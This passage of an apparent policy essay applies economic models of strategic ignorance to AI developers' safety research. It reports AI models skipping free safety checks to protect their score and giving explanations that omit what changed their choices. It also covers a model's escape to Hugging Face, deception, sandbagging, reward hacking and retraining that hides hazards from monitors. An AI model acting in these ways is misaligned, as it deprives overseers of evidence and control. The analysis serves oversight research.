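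Whether this helped o3's score depends on how often an unrepaired problem would cause a failure. If the chance is f, launching anyway earns an average of

100(1 − f) − 150f = 100 − 250f.

This is better than a certain cancellation if f is below 0.4. In the terms of the worked example, C is 100 and L is 250f. Tafveez's scenarios don't specify f, so o3 may have been either protecting its score sensibly or underestimating the danger.

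The other results fit the economic models less well. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected when it was free, even with the threat of cancellation. When inspection cost 60 points, adding the duty and the threat raised the inspection rate from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that a duty may make inspection seem like a standard procedure rather than an option, though his test can't establish this. If he is right, an AI model may treat a rule about findings as both a cost and a hint about what its user expects.

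Tafveez also changed one detail at a time in cases where an AI model had declined to look. Removing the price of inspection reversed between 91% and 100% of these decisions. Removing the duty reversed 64% of o3's decisions but only 8% of Sonnet 4.6's and none of GPT-5.5's, while Opus 4.8 had no such decisions to reverse. He chose cases where a change might matter, so the percentages don't show how often it would matter in general. The table has a similar limitation, because AI models had already tended not to look in some of its 50 scenarios.

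### What the AI models said about their choices

Each AI model also explained its decisions, and Tafveez had another AI model classify the explanations. That model classified none of the explanations for skipping an inspection as strategic ignorance, and almost all as weighing costs against benefits. But the test for strategic ignorance was strict, because an explanation had to present not knowing as useful in itself.

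The explanations also did not reliably show what had changed a decision. When Tafveez described loose records as a possible report, between 48% and 80% of the selected decisions changed, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the difference. Conversely, when the chance of a problem was higher, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this in at least 92% of explanations but changed its decision only 30% of the time. Tafveez therefore warns that an AI model might avoid information for reasons that never appear in its explanations.

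A planned experiment may help separate the possible motives. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, has registered a study in which a language model plays Dana, Weber and Kuang's game under different instructions about how to reason. The aim is to test whether this kind of avoidance can occur without a self-image to protect.

For the economic models, Tafveez's most useful result is that at least one AI model will decline free safety evidence when a finding could make it lose its reward. This doesn't show that a company would do the same, or that an AI model would when working for one. The scenarios used points rather than money, and each required a single decision. Tafveez also told the AI models what evidence they could inspect, how many points it would take and how likely it was to reveal a problem. In real research, someone must notice that a check is missing and work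 out how to do it, and an AI model that did this badly might leave no sign that it had avoided anything.

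## What the models predict for AI developers and interpretability research

The economic models so far describe drug companies, polluters and makers of medical devices. For an AI developer, the hidden hazard might be an AI model that deceives the people overseeing it.

### The worked example at an AI developer

| Quantity in the example | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Chance of a hazard (p) | Chance that a model has harmful aims or habits that ordinary tests have missed |
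| Cost of a search (k) | Researchers' time and computing power |
| Remedy cost (C) | Pausing, retraining or restricting the model, including any ground lost to rivals |
| Harm (H) | Damage the model does, up to a catastrophe |
| Expected payment (L) | Damages, fines and the developer's own losses if a hazard causes harm |
| Value of a clean result (B) | Customers won, regulators satisfied, or permission to carry on training |

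The best public evidence on k and C comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which uses detectors that read a model's internal activity. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the models it was about to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no figure for C.

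No one has a good estimate of p. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. As for L, no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the developer's expected payment is probably far below the harm.

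### Which rules depend on evidence of misalignment

A duty to act discourages firms from searching for hazards only if a finding can trigger that duty. Evidence that a model is misaligned rarely triggers one automatically.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to the duty in the worked example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's current policy defines the misalignment threshold by what a model can do and access, such as whether it could sabotage the training of its successors. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in public Risk Reports. Evidence of a tendency to deceive would weaken the company's argument that the model is safe, but no particular finding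 automatically triggers a pause. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. The board and an oversight trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks.

A developer that must act on any hazard it finds can avoid that duty by not searching. Ignorance doesn't protect a developer that must argue its model is safe, because it has less evidence to use if it has never looked inside the model. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, which commits it to searching. But the company itself judges both its effort and its argument.

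OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reported that bypassing safety mechanisms and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) are among its "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing ways to assess the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the sections on safeguards commit OpenAI to little because they specify no level of assurance.

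The monitoring rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 are firmer. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Of the rules considered here, this one ties a duty to act most directly to evidence from inside a model, but it applies to one activity rather than the whole model, and OpenAI's own staff judge the evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still writing the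 framework that would require this.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described levels of reasoning ability at which a model might undermine human control. The company called these levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk for them. In April 2026 it merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that update, judges it an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

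California's SB 53, passed in 2025, attaches a legal duty to some evidence of misalignment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so researchers can test for deception without creating a reportable incident. This protects search much as audit privilege did for polluters. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, probably far less than the cost of a two-week pause.

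The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader and stricter. Developers that sign it agree to assess risks, including the loss of control of a model, and to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. The developer makes the first judgement, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the Code allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

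SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 outside its main policy. Companies that want to keep their more ambitious promises unenforceable would be expected to separate the documents this way, but Anthropic says it does so because laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in their own ways.

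Some of these promises also depend on competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, but not if rivals are close behind with weaker safeguards. Both conditions make the remedy most burdensome for the leading developer, which is likely to meet new hazards first. In Ding's model, that developer has a further reason to avoid a finding, since rivals may hurry to catch up.

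### Tests that make mistakes

The worked example assumed that a search always gives the right answer, but interpretability evidence is noisy. A pattern of activity that looks like deception may occur because the model is processing a story about a liar, and a model with harmful aims may represent them in a way that no one recognises.

Let d be the share of hazards that a test catches, and a the share of safe models on which it raises a false alarm. Assume that the developer has a duty to act on every alarm and that a missed hazard counts as a clean result, because nobody can tell the difference. The developer's net gain from the test is

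B[(1 − p)(1 − a) + p(1 − d)] − pd(C − L) − (1 − p)aC − k.

The table uses the figures from the base example, with B = 20 and L = 100.

| | Perfect test | Catches 60%, 5% false alarms | Catches 60%, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean results | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.895 × 20 = 17.9 | 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 |
| Hazards found | −0.1 × 100 = −10 | −0.06 × 100 = −6 | −0.06 × 100 = −6 |
| False alarms | 0 | −0.045 × 200 = −9 | 0 |
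| Cost of the test | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Developer's net gain** | **+3** | **−2.1** | **+7.8** |
| **Society's net gain** | **+75** | **+34** | **+43** |

In the middle column, 85.5% of models are safe and pass, and 4% are hazardous but pass, so 89.5% of results are clean. The developer most prefers the test that misses hazards but never raises a false alarm. Society would prefer the perfect test by a wide margin.

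The model therefore predicts that developers will prefer tests that miss hazards to tests that raise false alarms. But a dislike of false alarms is poor evidence of strategic ignorance, because false alarms harm society almost as much as the developer. An extra percentage point of them lowers the developer's payoff by 1.98 and society's by 1.8. Catching one more percentage point of hazards, however, raises society's payoff by 0.8 and lowers the developer's by 0.12. A developer's refusal to make a cheap improvement that would catch more hazards without adding false alarms would therefore be stronger evidence.

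On these figures, the developer would gain most from a test that never found anything, with a gain of 15. That advantage disappears if customers and regulators know how good the tests are. Suppose they value a clean result in proportion to how much it lowers the chance of a hazard. A perfect test lowers it from 10% to zero, so a clean result is still worth 20. The test that catches 60% with no false alarms lowers it only to about 4.3%, so its clean result is worth about 11.5. The developer's net gain from the weaker test then falls from 7.8 to −0.2, and the perfect test becomes the better choice. So the prediction holds mainly where outsiders can't judge a test's quality, which is probably normal in interpretability today.

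A cheap second check also makes a sensitive test more attractive. If a check costing 10 could always tell real alarms from false ones, the developer's gain from the test in the middle column would rise from −2.1 to 6.75. OpenAI's monitoring works in stages like this. But whoever performs the second check has a reason to dismiss real alarms too. OpenAI's rule that staff are supposed to pause if they are still unsure after 30 minutes offers some protection.

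Someone could find out which errors a developer's tests make by planting hazards in some models, leaving others clean, and not telling the testers which are which. Anthropic researchers did part of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, partly by using interpretability. Four teams are too few to estimate how often such an audit misses a hazard, and without a clean model for comparison the exercise couldn't measure false alarms. The exercise still counts somewhat against the prediction, since a company that wanted weak tests would have little reason to measure their weakness. Anthropic also plans to test its auditing methods adversarially.

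### Research that triggers nothing

With B = 10, the developer gains 4 from a search if it may ignore the result and loses 6 if it must act. A developer choosing between two equally good methods would therefore use the one whose results carry no duty. Spending would probably move away from any method whose results began to trigger a duty. To test this, researchers would need data on how much staff time and computing power went to that method and to a similar one the rule didn't cover, before and after the rule changed.

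Plenty of published interpretability research could never trigger liability or a duty to act. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an individual neuron in a model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. No result of that study would have required anyone to pause. But scientists need to know how models store concepts before they can build a dependable test for deception, so even a developer that welcomed bad news would have reason to do this kind of work.

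Developers have also published findings that make their own models look worse. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that when it suppressed internal patterns related to the model's sense that it was being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This casts doubt on the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests, which makes Anthropic's clean results less valuable. A company that followed only the incentives in the worked example would not have run the experiment, or at least would not have published it.

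OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is harder to interpret. It tied a possible pause to evidence from inside its models and expanded the monitoring that produces such evidence. It also said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in had changed the other quantities in the model too, since such an incident makes a hazard seem more likely and the loss from ignoring it larger. OpenAI's conduct therefore may not contradict the model's prediction, even though it appears to. In the base example, raising L from 100 to 400 makes search worthwhile under a duty to act even when a clean result is worth nothing.

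The incident is also a rare example of a developer not searching. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. If he is right, OpenAI's estimate of p was too low, and neither a duty nor the fear of one had much effect on its failure to search. Companies naturally prefer this kind of explanation after an accident, but it is plausible. It also points to a different solution, because penalties do little to make companies look for hazards they don't suspect.

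### Cheaper remedies

In the base example with B = 10 and a duty to act, the net gain from searching is 14 − 0.1C, where C is the cost of the remedy. The developer searches if C is less than 140, so anything that makes misalignment cheaper to fix should lead to more search.

AI systems have begun to do some of the fixing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If the methods also worked on the largest models, C would fall for those failures.

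Published findings about misalignment have sometimes come with an easy fix. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that training a model on bad answers in one narrow area could make it misbehave more widely. They identified internal features responsible for this and found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. A developer should be happiest to find hazards of this kind. Researchers may also be happiest to write them up, since a problem with a solution makes a better paper.

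None of this shows whether cheaper remedies cause developers to search more. The automated researchers worked on failures that people already knew about, so the search came before the fixes. Better evidence would be a developer starting to search harder for one type of failure soon after a fix for it appeared, while searching as hard as before for other types.

A cheap remedy can also do harm if it removes the evidence and leaves the hazard. Suppose the developer can spend 20 to retrain a model until the test no longer detects the problem, although the model is as dangerous as before. If outsiders accept the new result as clean, the developer gains 3 from searching when B is 10, whereas it would lose 6 if it had to make the real repair. The developer searches more, but society is 7 worse off than if nobody had looked, because it pays for the test and the retraining without becoming any safer.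 Cotra worries about a version of this, in which models learn to do well on alignment tests.

Findings of dangerous capabilities differ because they may have commercial value. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. The announcement committed OpenAI to extra costs, but OpenAI also used it to tell customers that Astra could find unknown security flaws. A finding that a model deceives its users has no such commercial benefit, so a developer's openness about capabilities is weak evidence of how it would treat evidence of misalignment.

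### Outside investigators

A developer that lets outsiders examine its models can no longer decide alone what to look for. The economic models suggest that developers will care more about who gets access, what they may examine and what they may publish. If developers narrowed an evaluator's access after an unfavourable report, that would support this prediction.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. To prevent this, employees might watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator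 inside one laboratory might not be allowed to work at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories that the two organizations define beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

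The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and concern how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason for secrecy in a race like the one in Ding's model, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would give the same reason. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing.

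METR's access also made a disagreement with Anthropic public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the same report that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

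A developer that decides whether its own trigger has been met can be expected to resolve close calls in its own favour, and this looks like an example. But it is only one case, and it concerns the speed of research rather than misalignment. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it may have just read the evidence differently. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Without an outside investigator, the public would have known only the company's version.

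OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Agreeing the scope in advance affects the search for hazards more than the right to edit does, because the scope determines which hazards an assessor can look for.

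Developers can also keep an evaluator out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. A company might refuse for reasons other than fear of a finding, such as security or a tight schedule. Anthropic also accepts outside review in some cases. Its policy requires one when a model has passed its threshold for automated research and the company has cut important material from the public report, and also whenever the oversight trust asks for one. The company says it will work towards making outside review a regular practice, and it worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports in the year to October 2026.

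Outside investigations may replace a developer's own search rather than encourage it. Suppose that, in the base example with B = 10, outsiders are certain to find any hazard, at no cost to the developer. The developer would gain nothing by spending 5 to find it first, unless finding it early had some advantage. For instance, if an early repair cost 100 and a late one 200, the developer would be 5 better off after paying for its own search.

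### When clean results are valuable

In the base example, a developer with a duty to act and a perfect test searches only if a clean result is worth more than about 16.7. For an AI developer, the most valuable clean result may be one that lets it continue its work. OpenAI said it would gather more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned training run. If the company keeps to that, evidence of safety is worth as much to it as the run, which gives it a strong reason to look for that evidence.

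Anthropic uses clean results in a similar way. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company argued that the danger of sabotage by its models was low, partly because its alignment assessment had found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. When a developer is asked to justify continuing, an assessment that supports its case has a value that the same research would otherwise lack.

But rewarding clean results also makes weak tests more attractive. If a clean result were worth 300, the developer would gain 255 from the perfect test and 271 from the one that misses 40% of hazards, so the weak test's advantage would grow from 4.8 to 16. A rule that lets developers proceed only with evidence of safety should therefore produce more research, including more that is likely to miss hazards. One could test this by comparing how many planted hazards a developer's tests catch when a launch depends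 on the result and when it doesn't.

The value of a clean result also depends on what happens when a search does find a hazard. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Companies may fear that their findings will be used against them, as happened to Coors when its voluntary review of its brewery gave the state a case against it.

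The suit relies on what leaders said in public, so the most direct lesson for companies is to say less in public. It would discourage search if companies expected courts to obtain their internal findings as well. With B = 20, the developer in the base example gains only 3 from a perfect test, so an extra legal cost of more than 30 for each hazard it found would stop it from looking. But a defendant can use years of careful safety research to show a court that it took the danger seriously. The suit is too recent for any change in the companies' research to be visible.

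### Other reasons to search

Developers do far more interpretability research than a company with the incentives in the base example would. They may estimate B or L to be higher than the example assumes, but there are other explanations.

Many researchers work on safety because they care about it. They would resent an order not to look for hazards, and some would leave or complain publicly. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to let employees report breaches anonymously and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. It also shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, although before July 2026 it promised them to all staff with regular clearance. A manager at such a company who wanted to remain ignorant of hazards would need many employees to cooperate.

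Reputation is another possible motive. Publishing good safety research helps a company recruit scientists and reassure politicians, whatever the research finds. In the model, this benefit would therefore encourage honest tests as much as weak ones. At B = 10, a reputational gain of slightly more than 6 from any published search would outweigh the duty to act.

Interpretability can also improve products. OpenAI lists reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, among the misaligned behaviours it is trying to reduce. A model that fakes its test results when writing software annoys customers, so a company would look for the problem even if no law or promise required it.

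These motives predict different patterns of research. A developer that mainly wants better products should study failures that customers notice and neglect those that would appear only in rare, high-stakes situations. One that mainly wants a good reputation should favour research that outsiders can see. Researchers who want to prevent catastrophes should study the most dangerous failures, including ones with no known remedy. Published research includes all three kinds, and most projects would serve more than one motive. Stated reasons won't settle which motive is at work, because explanations can leave out what changed a decision, as those given by Tafveez's AI models often did.

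None of this evidence measures the searches that firms didn't make. As with the polluters' audits, a developer that rejected a promising test because it feared the result would leave the same public record as one that never thought of the test. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work and to have AI analyse them for problems. If those logs included the experiments that staff proposed and managers refused, with the reasons, an outside evaluator could begin to count the refusals.
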